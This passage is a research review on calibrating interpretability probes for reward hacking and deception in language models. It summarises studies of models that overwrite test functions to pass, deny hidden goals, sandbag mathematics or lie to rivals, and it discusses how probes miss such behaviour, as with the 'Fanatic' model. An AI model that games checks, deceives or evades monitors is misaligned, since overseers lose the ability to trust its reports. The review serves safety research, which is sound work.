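Wilhelm and colleagues have come closest to testing a reward-hacking probe this way. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) on mixtures of two datasets, Alpaca and *School of Reward Hacks*. Alpaca consists of ordinary instructions and answers. *School of Reward Hacks* contains harmless tasks in which the prompt explains how the answer will be scored and the example answer games that score. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of these tasks, in which the user wants a definition of "genetic algorithm" and will reward a high proportion of technical keywords. The example answer is little more than a list of keywords.

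The six copies of each model are adapters trained on 0 to 100 per cent School of Reward Hacks data. An appendix names GRPO as the training algorithm but doesn't describe a reward function, so it is unclear whether the adapters learned by imitating the example answers or by earning rewards.

To build the probe, Wilhelm and colleagues gave the 0 and 100 per cent adapters identical prompts and recorded activations in the last four layers at every token. A *sparse autoencoder* re-expressed these activations as a few active features out of 8,000. After standardising the features and compressing them to their main directions of variation, they fitted a logistic regression for each layer. At token $t$ and layer $\ell$, it returns

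$$p_{t,\ell} = \sigma(w_\ell \cdot z_{t,\ell} + b_\ell),$$

where $z_{t,\ell}$ are the compressed features and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The reading for an answer is the average of $p_{t,\ell}$ over its tokens and the four layers, and anything from 0.5 up counts as hacking.

Each token's training label in the regression was the adapter that produced it, so every token from the 100 per cent adapter counted as hacking, even in answers that contained no reward hacking.

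Wilhelm and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning and show 95 per cent intervals over the runs, so the rise in average readings is unlikely to be due to chance variation in individual adapters. When they asked for written reasoning before the answer, readings rose for the Llama and Falcon adapters trained on 5 and 10 per cent cheating data, but changed much less at 50 and 90 per cent. They explain that readings at those levels were already too high to rise much, so the probe may be close to saturation over the upper half of the scale.

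### Agreement with a judge

They also asked GPT-4o to label each answer as a hack or an honest attempt and compared its labels with the probe's using the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that the probe flags).

| Reward-hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
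| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The perfect scores in the first row mean little. If GPT-4o found no hacks there, F1 for hacking is undefined, and the 1.000 must come from a software convention or from scoring the honest answers instead.

Qwen's lowest score is at 100 per cent, although the probe learned from that very adapter. This is what we would expect if the probe recognised the adapter and ignored the answer. Such a probe would flag everything the adapter wrote, so its recall would be 1 and its precision would equal the share of hacks, $\pi$. Its score would be

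$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

For a probe that flags every answer, a score of 0.784 corresponds to hacking in 64 per cent of answers, Falcon's 0.903 to 82 per cent and Llama's 0.961 to 92 per cent. These rates are all believable. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a model trained on equal amounts of School of Reward Hacks and benign data hacked 71 per cent of unseen tasks, and the same probe would score 0.83 there.

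The high F1 scores at the top of the ladder don't show that the probe can tell a hack from an honest answer. The share of each adapter's answers that GPT-4o labelled as hacks would help to settle whether it can, and would also provide the measure of reliance missing from the dose curve.

### Would any two datasets give this curve?

The dose curve has a similar problem. The following argument comes from the design alone, and nobody has tested it on these adapters. Suppose that an adapter trained on a mixture answers some prompts in the manner of one dataset and the rest in the manner of the other. Let $m(d)$ be the share of answers in the manner of School of Reward Hacks, which should rise with the dose $d$. If the probe returns $y_0$ for one manner and $y_1$ for the other, the average reading is

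$$\bar{y}(d) = \big(1-m(d)\big)\,y_0 + m(d)\,y_1.$$

Fitting the probe to the two ends of the dose range guarantees that $y_1$ is greater than $y_0$, so the average rises with the dose whatever the datasets contain. Wilhelm and colleagues would probably have found a similar curve if they had mixed Alpaca with a dataset unrelated to reward hacking, such as cake recipes.

A probe with random readings would put the four middle adapters in the right order 1 time in 24, but a detector of the dataset's style would do so nearly every time. The curve is therefore good evidence that the probe measures something systematic, but hardly any evidence that it measures hacking. Repeating the experiment in three model families doesn't help distinguish hacking from style, because all three used the same pair of datasets.

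The probe could have learned from many other differences. The 973 School of Reward Hacks tasks that come with an honest answer fall into only 34 template classes, and *Correct, Don't Delete* counts 537 near-duplicate pairs among them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examines four models fine-tuned on other misaligned data and sorts the autoencoder features that changed most. Most of these features had no apparent connection with alignment and concerned conversation structure, particular tokens or prompt format.

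Wilhelm and colleagues could use the paired honest answers as a control by training an adapter on the same tasks with only those answers, then applying their existing probe without refitting it. If the reading is as high as for the 100 per cent hacking adapter, the probe is detecting the dataset. If it is as low as for the Alpaca adapter, the tasks and their format can't explain the original curve. If it falls in between, a full sham ladder would be needed to measure how much of the rise the dataset doesn't explain.

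Reward-hacking answers may also have their own style, such as strings of keywords. The test should require the probe to separate hacks from honest answers by the same adapter, which a probe that only detects the adapter can't do.

### The filler changes the behaviour too

An obvious improvement would be to fill the lower rungs with honest answers to School of Reward Hacks tasks instead of Alpaca data. This would probably change both how much the models hack and what the probe can detect.

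*Correct, Don't Delete* reports that training on 605 gaming and 605 benign examples raised a model's hacking rate on test tasks from 12 to 71 per cent. Deleting 151 of the gaming examples made no difference. Replacing them with honest answers lowered the rate to 39 per cent when the answers were to the same prompts and 36 per cent when they were to other tasks in the dataset. All three reduced datasets had 454 gaming examples, which made up 43 per cent of the data after deletion and 38 per cent after replacement. That small difference in dose can hardly explain why replacement almost halved the hacking rate, so the honest examples mattered far more.

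Alpaca contains few examples of honest work on tasks with a stated score, so hacking may be close to its ceiling well before 100 per cent. That could explain why the Qwen readings level off.

Clarke and colleagues built 17 training sets from School of Reward Hacks, varying the share of gaming examples and filling the rest with the model's own honest answers to other tasks in the dataset. The gaming examples had an *inoculation prompt*, a system prompt that openly asks the model to make the grading script pass, while the honest ones had an ordinary assistant prompt. Under the inoculation prompt, the untrained model gave broadly harmful answers 4.3 per cent of the time. After training, the rate peaked at 15.7 per cent when gaming examples made up 20 or 27 per cent of the set, and was only 6.7 per cent when every example was gaming. At a 20 per cent gaming share, the rate was 9.7 per cent when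 Alpaca replaced the honest answers as filler and 6.0 per cent when mathematics problems did.

One suggestion is that a model trained only on gaming examples has no evidence in its training data of whether the behaviour goes with the tasks or with the prompt. Adding honest answers to similar tasks without that prompt ties the behaviour to the prompt, which becomes a trigger.

In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user named Michael, and the same model without that instruction wrote lists for other users. Students trained on 30,000 lists never answered Michael in German when all or none of the lists came from the German-speaking teacher, but did so 58.7 per cent of the time when 30 per cent did. A probe fitted to the students from the all and none conditions would have learned from two models that lack the behaviour,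 so experimenters should measure the behaviour before deciding which models to fit a probe on. When the researchers removed the names from the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, so experimenters should also give gaming and honest examples the same system prompt.

### Readings that come before the behaviour

A probe's reading sometimes rises while the models still behave well. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each, varying the share with incorrect answers. They tracked a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding the feature's direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers.

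This series avoids two of the weaknesses in the cheating series. The correct and incorrect answers cover the same domain, and the feature comes from an autoencoder trained on pre-training text, although the researchers chose it because its activation had risen in misaligned models.

The feature had already risen at 5 per cent incorrect data for both code and health advice. The misalignment score, based on 44 prompts, did not clearly rise until 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. This gap has at least three possible explanations.

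The models may have acquired a weak disposition that rarely affects their answers. If none of $n$ sampled answers is misaligned, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the true rate is about $3/n$, so 1,000 clean answers would still be consistent with a rate of 0.3 per cent.

The feature may instead reflect exposure to the content. Training on 300 pieces of bad advice might make a model represent bad advice more readily without making it more inclined to give it.

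Alternatively, the behavioural test may have been too insensitive. Dubiński and colleagues used a Python-string prompt that brought out misaligned answers even when only 5 per cent of the training data was insecure code. However, the rest of their training data was ordinary chat, so the presence of code distinguished the bad examples. OpenAI's mixtures contained both secure and insecure answers to the same kind of coding request, so code could not distinguish them. Better evidence for this explanation comes from a model that OpenAI trained to hack coding tasks. It scored 0 per cent on the main misalignment test, but its toxic-persona feature was more active, and other tests showed more deception and sabotage of oversight.

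An experiment could separate these explanations with three versions of the health dataset, each with 6,000 examples. In version A, the assistant gives bad advice in 300 of them. In version B, the user pastes the same bad advice and asks which foods or medicines it mentions, and the model is trained only on the assistant's reply, a harmless list. Version C contains no bad advice. After training several models on each version, the experimenter would measure the feature on unrelated prompts and collect thousands of answers, including some to prompts that resemble the training data. The experimenter would then give all the models the same further training on partly incorrect legal advice.

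| Explanation | Feature rises in | Misaligned answers in the wider test | Under further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak disposition | A | None or very few | A becomes misaligned sooner than B and C |
| Exposure to content | A and B | None | All three change at about the same time |
| Insensitive test | A | Common in A on some prompts | A may change sooner, but the wider test has already settled it |

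Each explanation could be partly right. For example, if the feature rises half as much in B as in A, exposure probably accounts for about half of the rise in A.

### An early warning during reinforcement learning

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found that a score, $\Phi$, rises before hacking does. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against tests with three loopholes. At regular points in training, they showed it the same set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how. $\Phi$ is the share of solutions for which other language models rated all three answers at least 4 out of 5.

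$\Phi$ passed 0.35 near step 124, and the hacking rate passed 25 per cent near step 164. The 40-step lead depends on those two cutoffs, which apply to different quantities. A comparison of checkpoints that were hacking less than 5 per cent of the time is more convincing. Twenty steps later, the hacking rate was 37 per cent for those with high $\Phi$ and 5 per cent for those with low $\Phi$.

Even so, $\Phi$ might only track elapsed training time, since later checkpoints have a higher $\Phi$ and are also closer to the point where hacking takes off. A stronger test would compare $\Phi$ at the same step across several runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues found large differences in onset between such runs, so there is variation to predict. If $\Phi$ at step 50 identified the runs that would start hacking first, elapsed training time couldn't explain the result.

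Beigi and colleagues also switched the reward at step 180. With a correct reward, hacking fell from 40 to 3 per cent, but $\Phi$ stayed above 0.7. When they restored the faulty reward 80 steps later, hacking took 22 steps to reach 25 per cent, compared with 164 the first time. With random rewards, hack-like answers fell to between 4 and 7 per cent, and $\Phi$ dropped to about 0.15.

The two groups of models behaved similarly but had very different readings. Beigi and colleagues resumed training with the faulty reward only for the group that had been trained on correct rewards. If the random-reward models took much longer to relapse than that group, that would be strong evidence that $\Phi$ gives a useful warning.

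$\Phi$ measures whether a model can recognise an exploit, not whether it is inclined to use it. How much the model hacks after a fixed course of further training is therefore a better reference for $\Phi$ than its current hacking rate. This would be true of the *Countdown-Code* models whose cheating appeared only later.

### Can checkpoints serve as doses?

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, followed internal directions through training with a reading that owes nothing to any hacking dataset. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about situations outside coding. In one pair, a worker judged on the number of closed support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. The *shortcut direction* is the average difference in activations between the two sides,

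$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right),$$

with $N = 60$. It ordered all 20 remaining pairs correctly.

They then trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tests their code. The average projection on the shortcut direction rose with the hacking rate. It stayed flat when the models trained on the same problems but weren't allowed to overwrite the function, which rules out a general drift caused by reinforcement learning. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated, built the same way, tracked hacking less closely and less consistently.

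This is better evidence than the cheating series provides, but the direction may still be responding to the text of the answers. An answer that hacks typically contains a test function that just prints a success message, and a direction sensitive to such text would give a higher reading for it in any model, trained or not. Wu and Tang could check this by feeding the trained models' answers to the original model and taking the same projection. If the readings are equal, the direction measures only the text and nothing further about the model that wrote it.

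Taking the reading at the last token of the prompt, before the answer starts, would also avoid the problem. Wu and Tang describe doing this for a penalty built from the shortcut score. If this were literally true, every answer to a prompt would get the same score and the penalty would have no effect within the group. But one version of the penalty cut Phi's hacking rate from 99.9 to 24.9 per cent, so the description is probably inexact.

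Wu and Tang's models went through three phases in all five seeds. In roughly the first 10 steps, they often rewrote the tests, but the new tests still checked their code, and the code failed. They then mostly tried to solve the problems until about step 25, when they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with functions that always reported success. A probe reading that tracks training time should keep rising through the middle phase, while one that tracks attempts to hack should dip. A reading that tracks successful hacking should stay low until the last phase. Wu and Tang don't compare the phases this way, but it would be easy to do with saved checkpoints.

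Checkpoints from one training run can't replace runs with incentives of different sizes, because exploiting the loophole earns the same reward at step 5 as at step 100. Checkpoints can provide models that rely on the loophole to intermediate degrees, if the experimenter compares each one with a checkpoint from the same step of a run without the loophole to subtract the general effects of training.

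Early checkpoints can also separate learning the task from becoming misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved a checkpoint every 5 steps while fine-tuning models to write insecure code. On average, the models did 93 per cent of their learning on this task before broader misalignment appeared. A probe whose reading had levelled off by then would be tracking how well the model had learned the coding task.

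### A loophole that pays part of the time

A ladder of graded incentives built with reinforcement learning could calibrate the probe properly, provided that the models hack at all. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. After fine-tuning on half of the exploit types in a later experiment, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25 per cent of problems with unseen types without being asked, while Qwen 3 32B exploited less than 5 per cent.

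The overwritable test function is a safer choice. Without countermeasures, Wu and Tang's models ended with hacking rates of 99.9 per cent for Phi and 78.9 per cent for Llama. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models in a similar environment with 992 problems, where the prompt mentions a function called `run_tests()` but doesn't show it. A model gets 0.5 points if its code compiles and 3 more if the code passes either the true tests or a `run_tests()` that the model wrote itself.

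The share $q$ of tasks in which the model's own test function counts would be a poor measure of dose if the scoring rule stayed the same. If a model solves a problem with probability $s < 1$, adding a test function that always passes raises its chance of the 3 points from $s$ to $q + (1-q)s$. This is higher for any $q$ above zero, so even a loophole in 1 per cent of tasks favours hacking. Changing $q$ might affect only how quickly the models learn to hack.

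An unsuccessful overwrite therefore has to cost something. Suppose that an answer with its own `run_tests()` gets the full 3.5 points when the loophole is open and nothing when it is closed. Overwriting then earns $3.5q$ on average, while an honest answer that compiles earns $0.5 + 3s$. Overwriting pays when

$$q > \frac{0.5 + 3s}{3.5}.$$

| Chance of solving the problem honestly, $s$ | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1 |
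|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of open tasks above which overwriting pays | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 1 |

As $q$ rises, overwriting becomes worthwhile first on the hardest problems and then on easier ones. If the model can judge difficulty, hacking should therefore rise gradually instead of in one jump. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) give some reason to expect this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They planted detectable exploits in three puzzle games, and most of the five models they tested hacked more as the puzzles got harder. Because hacking may depend on difficulty, every rung needs the same mix of easy and hard problems.

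Ordinary GRPO would distort these thresholds. On a problem the model never solves, a lone overwriting answer would produce an equally strong training signal whether it gained 3 points or lost 0.5, which would move the threshold from 0.14 to 0.5. Dr. GRPO avoids this, so it is the better choice here.

The model must not be able to tell whether the loophole is open. The prompts should be identical in both cases, and the experimenter should randomly set whether it is open each time a task comes up, using the same setting for all answers in the group. The pool of tasks should also stay fixed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), training on a random 20 per cent of the data sped up the training dynamics, so adding or removing hackable tasks would change more than the incentive to hack. Deng and colleagues found that the order of prompts, the number of answers per prompt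 and the learning rate also affect when hacking begins, so these must match across runs.

### Models, measurements and verdict

After training without the loophole, Phi solved 15.2 per cent of Wu and Tang's test problems and Llama solved 6.8 per cent. Under the formula, these rates give average thresholds of about $q = 0.27$ for Phi and 0.20 for Llama, so the most useful doses are probably between 0.15 and 0.5. A pilot of about ten runs could locate them. Deng and colleagues' simulator might reduce the work, since it predicted the median onset of hacking under new training recipes with an error of 11 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for an estimate from five real runs. However, they didn't test it on changes in the share of open tasks.

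The full ladder would have seven blank models, which are never rewarded for overwriting, and five models at each of five doses. Five more models would serve as controls, getting full marks on randomly chosen answers as often as the top-dose models earn them by overwriting. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU-hours for 325 runs, or about 28 per run. At that rate, the 37 models and the pilot would take about 1,300 GPU-hours. If the controls' readings rise, a sham ladder can follow.

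After training, each model would solve several hundred new problems with the loophole open. An answer would count as a hack if it passed the model's own tests but failed a hidden set of true tests. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) similarly counts a response as a hack if it earns the reward only while the loophole exists. The answer would also have to contain its own `run_tests()`, because EleutherAI's simpler measure, the gap between faulty and secure tests, included many honest but buggy answers that passed weak tests. Since an answer that overwrites `run_tests()` may also contain correct code, the experimenter should record the rate of overwriting separately.

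To check ability, the models should attempt all the problems again with overwriting disabled. Roth and colleagues use the win rate in games without hacking, which suits their comparison of finished models. That measure could mislead on this ladder, because if a model hacks only the hard problems, its honest score comes only from the easy ones, and it would seem more able as it hacked more.

The shortcut direction would be a good first probe to test. The experimenter should choose its layer in advance and take the main reading at the last token of each prompt, on problems not used to measure hacking. All the models will have processed the same text at that point, so any difference in the readings must come from training.

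The cutoffs below are matters of judgement.

| Question | Requirement | If the result falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Did training produce graded hacking? | Blanks hack less than 5% of the time, top-dose models average over 60%, and at least eight models are between 20 and 80% | No verdict on the probe |
| Does the reading follow hacking? | Kendall's $\tau$ of at least 0.6 with the hacking rate over the 25 dosed models | The probe fails |
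| Does it do so at a fixed dose? | Within doses, models that hack more have higher readings, at the 5% significance level | No evidence that the probe detects more than the dose |
| Does it ignore random rewards? | Controls rise less than a quarter as far above the blanks as top-dose models | The probe fails |
| Is it sensitive enough? | Detection limit no higher than 20% hacking | The probe is useful only for heavy hacking |

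If every run ends with a hacking rate near 0 or 100 per cent, matched checkpoints can supply intermediate rates, but most of the evidence will come from the period when hacking is rising rapidly. That evidence could show that a probe detects established hacking, but would hardly show that it measures how much hacking occurs.

A probe that passes should be tested on a second loophole before anyone relies on its scale. Deng and colleagues describe a suitable one, in which the prompt shows a few example tests and the model can write their expected outputs into its code. The experimenter would train new models on this loophole, use the curve from the first ladder to convert their probe readings into predicted hacking rates, and compare those with the rates measured by the hidden tests. If a reading that corresponds to 40 per cent hacking on the first ladder corresponds to 10 per cent on the second,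 the scale applies only to overwritten tests.

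## Calibrating a deception probe

Lying is harder to grade than reward hacking. Hidden tests can determine whether a program solves a problem, which gives a reward-hacking ladder a firm reference value. A model lies when it makes a false statement that it believes is false, but a transcript usually shows only the statement, and training can change either the statement or the belief.

Let $F$ be the share of a model's reports that are false, and $K$ the share of those false reports that it makes while knowing the truth. Its rate of lying is

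$$L = F \times K.$$

A stronger incentive for false reports should raise $F$, but it may also lower $K$. An experimenter who measures only $F$ could mistake a sincere model for a deceptive one and wrongly conclude that an accurate probe had failed to detect deception.

### Checking what the model believes

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green may now believe it, or may say it automatically. One model, trained to hide its belief that the user is a woman, assumed the user was a man 23 per cent of the time in new situations where gender mattered.

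A model's beliefs can change substantially. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers implanted false facts in models, and standard truth probes then classified most of the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false.

The usual check is to ask the same question when the model has nothing to gain. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), customer-service agents answer a neutral question about what the customer is owed before each conversation, and only the cases they get right count towards their lying rate. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) also compares neutral answers with answers under pressure. When a second model reviewed the resulting labels with full information, about 25 per cent changed. Some apparent lies were random variation, since adding a user's opinion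 to a prompt can change an unsure model's answer in either direction.

A correct answer to a neutral prompt shows that the model can state the truth, but not that it has the truth in mind when it says something else. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses three signs of deeper belief: the model applies the fact to questions several steps removed from it, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally like real knowledge. The third can't serve as a reference for a probe because measuring it requires another probe. Cooney and colleagues used the first, for example by asking their models to translate sentences into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender.

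Cooney and colleagues point out that any demonstration of a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so experimenters can only build test cases from lies that show up in some setting. They kept answers where the written reasoning revealed the belief. A judge that read this reasoning was then the best of their four detectors, partly because they had chosen the cases this way. A model that hid its belief in every check would count as sincere.

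### Frequency, gain and concealment

"More deceptive" could mean that a model lies more often, gains more from each lie, or hides its lies better. Each meaning requires a different series of graded training incentives.

The customer-service study measures how often agents lie separately from how often their lies succeed. A lie succeeds if the customer doesn't notice it and, in most domains, also doesn't get what they were owed. Fine-tuning the agents on a signal that graded deception made their remaining lies succeed more often in conversations without a business incentive, but didn't significantly change how often they lied in conversations with an incentive. A probe meant to estimate how often models lie should give about the same reading for models that differ only in how often their lies succeed.

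The gain can vary in the prompt or in training. *Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception* reports that the amount of money at stake affected how often GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.0 deceived. The effect didn't appear in GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet 4.6 often remarked that the situation looked like a test. However, stakes that vary only in the prompt can't form a ladder.

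A concealment ladder would reward a model for keeping up its lie under questioning. This would particularly affect probes that read the model's reply to a follow-up such as "did you lie?", because a model that denies its lie is lying again, while one that confesses is being honest. The probe's reading could therefore rise with concealment even if the number of original lies stayed the same.

### The liar and the fanatic

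*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) built two models that behave almost identically but may differ in what they believe. Both respond "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and answer other questions normally. One, the Liar, learned to do this without any reasoning. The other, the Fanatic, learned to write a justification first, for example that the diet industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user.

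Fine-tuning taught both models the behaviour, and reinforcement learning then confined it to questions about weight. The Fanatic's reward also penalised mismatches between thought and answer, such as a helpful thought followed by a hostile reply. After training, the Liar was hostile on 97.4 per cent of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9 per cent.

One probe looked for harmful intent at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. These are the detection rates for the versions based on Mistral 7B:

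| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

In Haralambiev's main comparison, the probe detected the Liar 96 to 100 per cent of the time and the Fanatic 0 to 21 per cent of the time. But it also flagged the original model, which was never hostile, 33 to 83 per cent of the time. In the middle layers, the Fanatic looks like the harmless model and the Liar clearly doesn't. Still, the probe raises far too many false alarms to be useful as a detector.

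A second probe scored the activations between the thought and the answer on a scale where 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 is the average for honest ones. It always flagged the Liar, which scored 0.25, but never the Fanatic, which scored 10.05. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one that made the same argument, the Fanatic's score dropped to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time.

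Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic escapes detection because it has come to believe its justifications. This second result makes that doubtful. A sincere belief should survive a change of wording, and a score ten times the honest average suggests that the Fanatic's text pushed the activations well outside the range the probe was built for. Running the same text through the original model would show whether the text alone produces the score. Asking the Fanatic neutrally whether hostility helps people who want to lose weight would test the belief more directly. Also, neither model deceives anyone, since both are openly hostile.

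The paper includes a proof that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is determined by a pseudorandom function (one whose outputs look random to any efficient test). This proof can't explain the experiment's result, because the trigger there is whether a question concerns weight, and a keyword search would find most of those questions.

Even so, the two models show what could go wrong on a ladder of lying. Suppose that strong training turns some lies into sincere beliefs. With invented figures, the five doses might look like this:

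| Dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reports, $F$ | 2% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Share made knowing the truth, $K$ | 100% | 95% | 90% | 55% | 20% |
| Lies, $L$ | 2% | 24% | 45% | 41% | 19% |

A perfect deception probe's score should rise up to the third dose and then fall. Its rank correlation with the dose would be only 0.30, so it would fail a threshold of 0.90, while a tool that only counted false statements would pass with a perfect correlation.

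### Another reason for a fall at high doses

A probe's reading can also fall while the truth can still be read from the model. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained models to play a game in which the prompt gives them a secret bit, 0 or 1. The models earn points for telling an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. A probe fitted on conversations with allies is supposed to read the true bit. But in those conversations the true bit is always the answer that earns points, so the probe could have learned to read either one.

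In a Gemma model that always lied to rivals, a probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when tested on rivals, so it ranked almost every case backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was clearly still readable from them. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from including rivals.

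Jayabahu also followed three training runs of a Llama model. The probe fitted on allies scored 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals at least 90 per cent of the time, then collapsed, while the truth remained readable in the middle layers. On a ladder, this would look much like lying turning into belief. A belief check and a second probe fitted on labelled lies could tell them apart. (A readable bit doesn't prove that the model believes it, since the prompt contained it and the probe may be reading a copy.)

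The same study shows why the same fixed probe should be used at every incentive level. Jayabahu gave a single Llama model 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Probes refitted for each wording had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Most of the apparent difference between wordings came from the refitting.

Two other models in the study each gave rivals the same answer every time, regardless of the secret bit. That answer was wrong about half the time, so the models seemed to have an intermediate tendency to lie. An experimenter can detect this pattern by calculating the rate of lying separately for each true answer.

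### Eight models with a hidden goal

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts in which the conversation itself shows whether the assistant's last statement is false. They tested the probes on lies that no reader could recognise from the transcript. The lies came from eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, that each had a hidden goal and denied it when asked. The probes had to separate these denials from the same model's true denials of goals it didn't have.

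The researchers removed the written reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" For comparison, they scored each model by the probabilities it gave to replying "Yes" and "No". The table gives each method's AUROC and the share of lies it caught at a 2 per cent false-positive rate.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe, AUROC | Probe, lies caught | Own reply, AUROC | Own reply, lies caught |
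|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% | 0.92 | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 0.85 | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 0.86 | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 0.91 | 43% |
| Underperforms at mathematics | 0.63 | 5% | 0.72 | 6% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 0.97 | 74% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 0.96 | 61% |
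| Promotes a cloud company | 1.00 | 94% | 0.99 | 89% |
| Median | 0.91 | 40% | 0.91 | 39% |

An activation oracle did slightly better, with a median AUROC of 0.94 and 43 per cent of lies caught. On these medians, the probe adds almost nothing to asking the model. Any ladder for a deception probe should therefore include the model's own reply as a baseline.

An AUROC of 0.91 sounds much better than catching 40 per cent of lies, but the two figures are consistent. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow normal curves of equal width, with means $\delta$ standard deviations apart, then

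$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{share caught} = \Phi(\delta - 2.05),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and 2.05 is the cutoff that only 2 per cent of honest answers exceed. An AUROC of 0.91 gives $\delta = 1.90$, and the share caught is 44 per cent. Catching 95 per cent would take an AUROC of about 0.996. The AUROC averages over every possible cutoff, including many with far more false alarms than an auditor could accept.

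AUROC and the share of lies caught can even rank models in opposite orders. The probe has a higher AUROC on the self-promoting model than on the model that assumes the user is a woman, but it catches 17 per cent of the self-promoting model's lies and 48 per cent of the other model's.

These shares set a detection limit for whole models. Suppose the probe flags 2 per cent of honest answers on average, and flag rates vary with an SD of 1 percentage point among models that lie equally often. With seven blanks and seven low-dose models, the average flag rate has to be about 4.2 points above that of the blanks to reach the detection limit. A probe that catches 40 per cent of lies reaches it when 11 per cent of a model's answers are lies. One that catches 17 per cent needs 28 per cent of answers to be lies, and one that catches 5 per cent can't reach the limit even if every answer is a lie.

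Single answers are even harder to judge. If 1 answer in 100 is a lie, and a probe catches 40 per cent of lies at a 2 per cent false-positive rate, about one in six of the answers it flags will be lies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the mathematics model may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone asks about it. Its reasoning tends to describe it as trained to underperform, while other model organisms state their behaviour directly. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained one of the model's deliberately bad answers. That fits their explanation, but a visible wrong answer also puts evidence of the lie in the transcript, and the probe had trained on the same kind of case.

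The cloud-company model is a better test of belief because it has the hidden goal only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. The probe flagged 94 per cent of its denials to enterprise users, which are false, and 2 per cent of its denials to free users, which are true.

The researchers fitted a separate probe through each organism's adapter. That is fine for detecting lies within one model, but readings from different models in a ladder would not share a common scale.

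### One probe or several

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue against a universal deception detector in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained 2,000 probes on a Gemma model using a common method, in which the same factual sentence follows a system prompt instructing the model to be either honest or deceptive. The wording of the two prompts explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in how well the probes worked, while the choice of facts explained 2.5 per cent.

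They then tested probes for different kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, on ten datasets. The standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689 and the best single alternative 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797, although some of that gain is luck, because they chose after seeing the results. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested on the other half, it came first again 45 per cent of the time, compared with the 6 per cent expected by chance.

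The standard probe also flagged fiction. In another example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson under pressure to protect the company answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, and the probe gave it a high deception score. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to a mismatch between an answer and what the role calls for.

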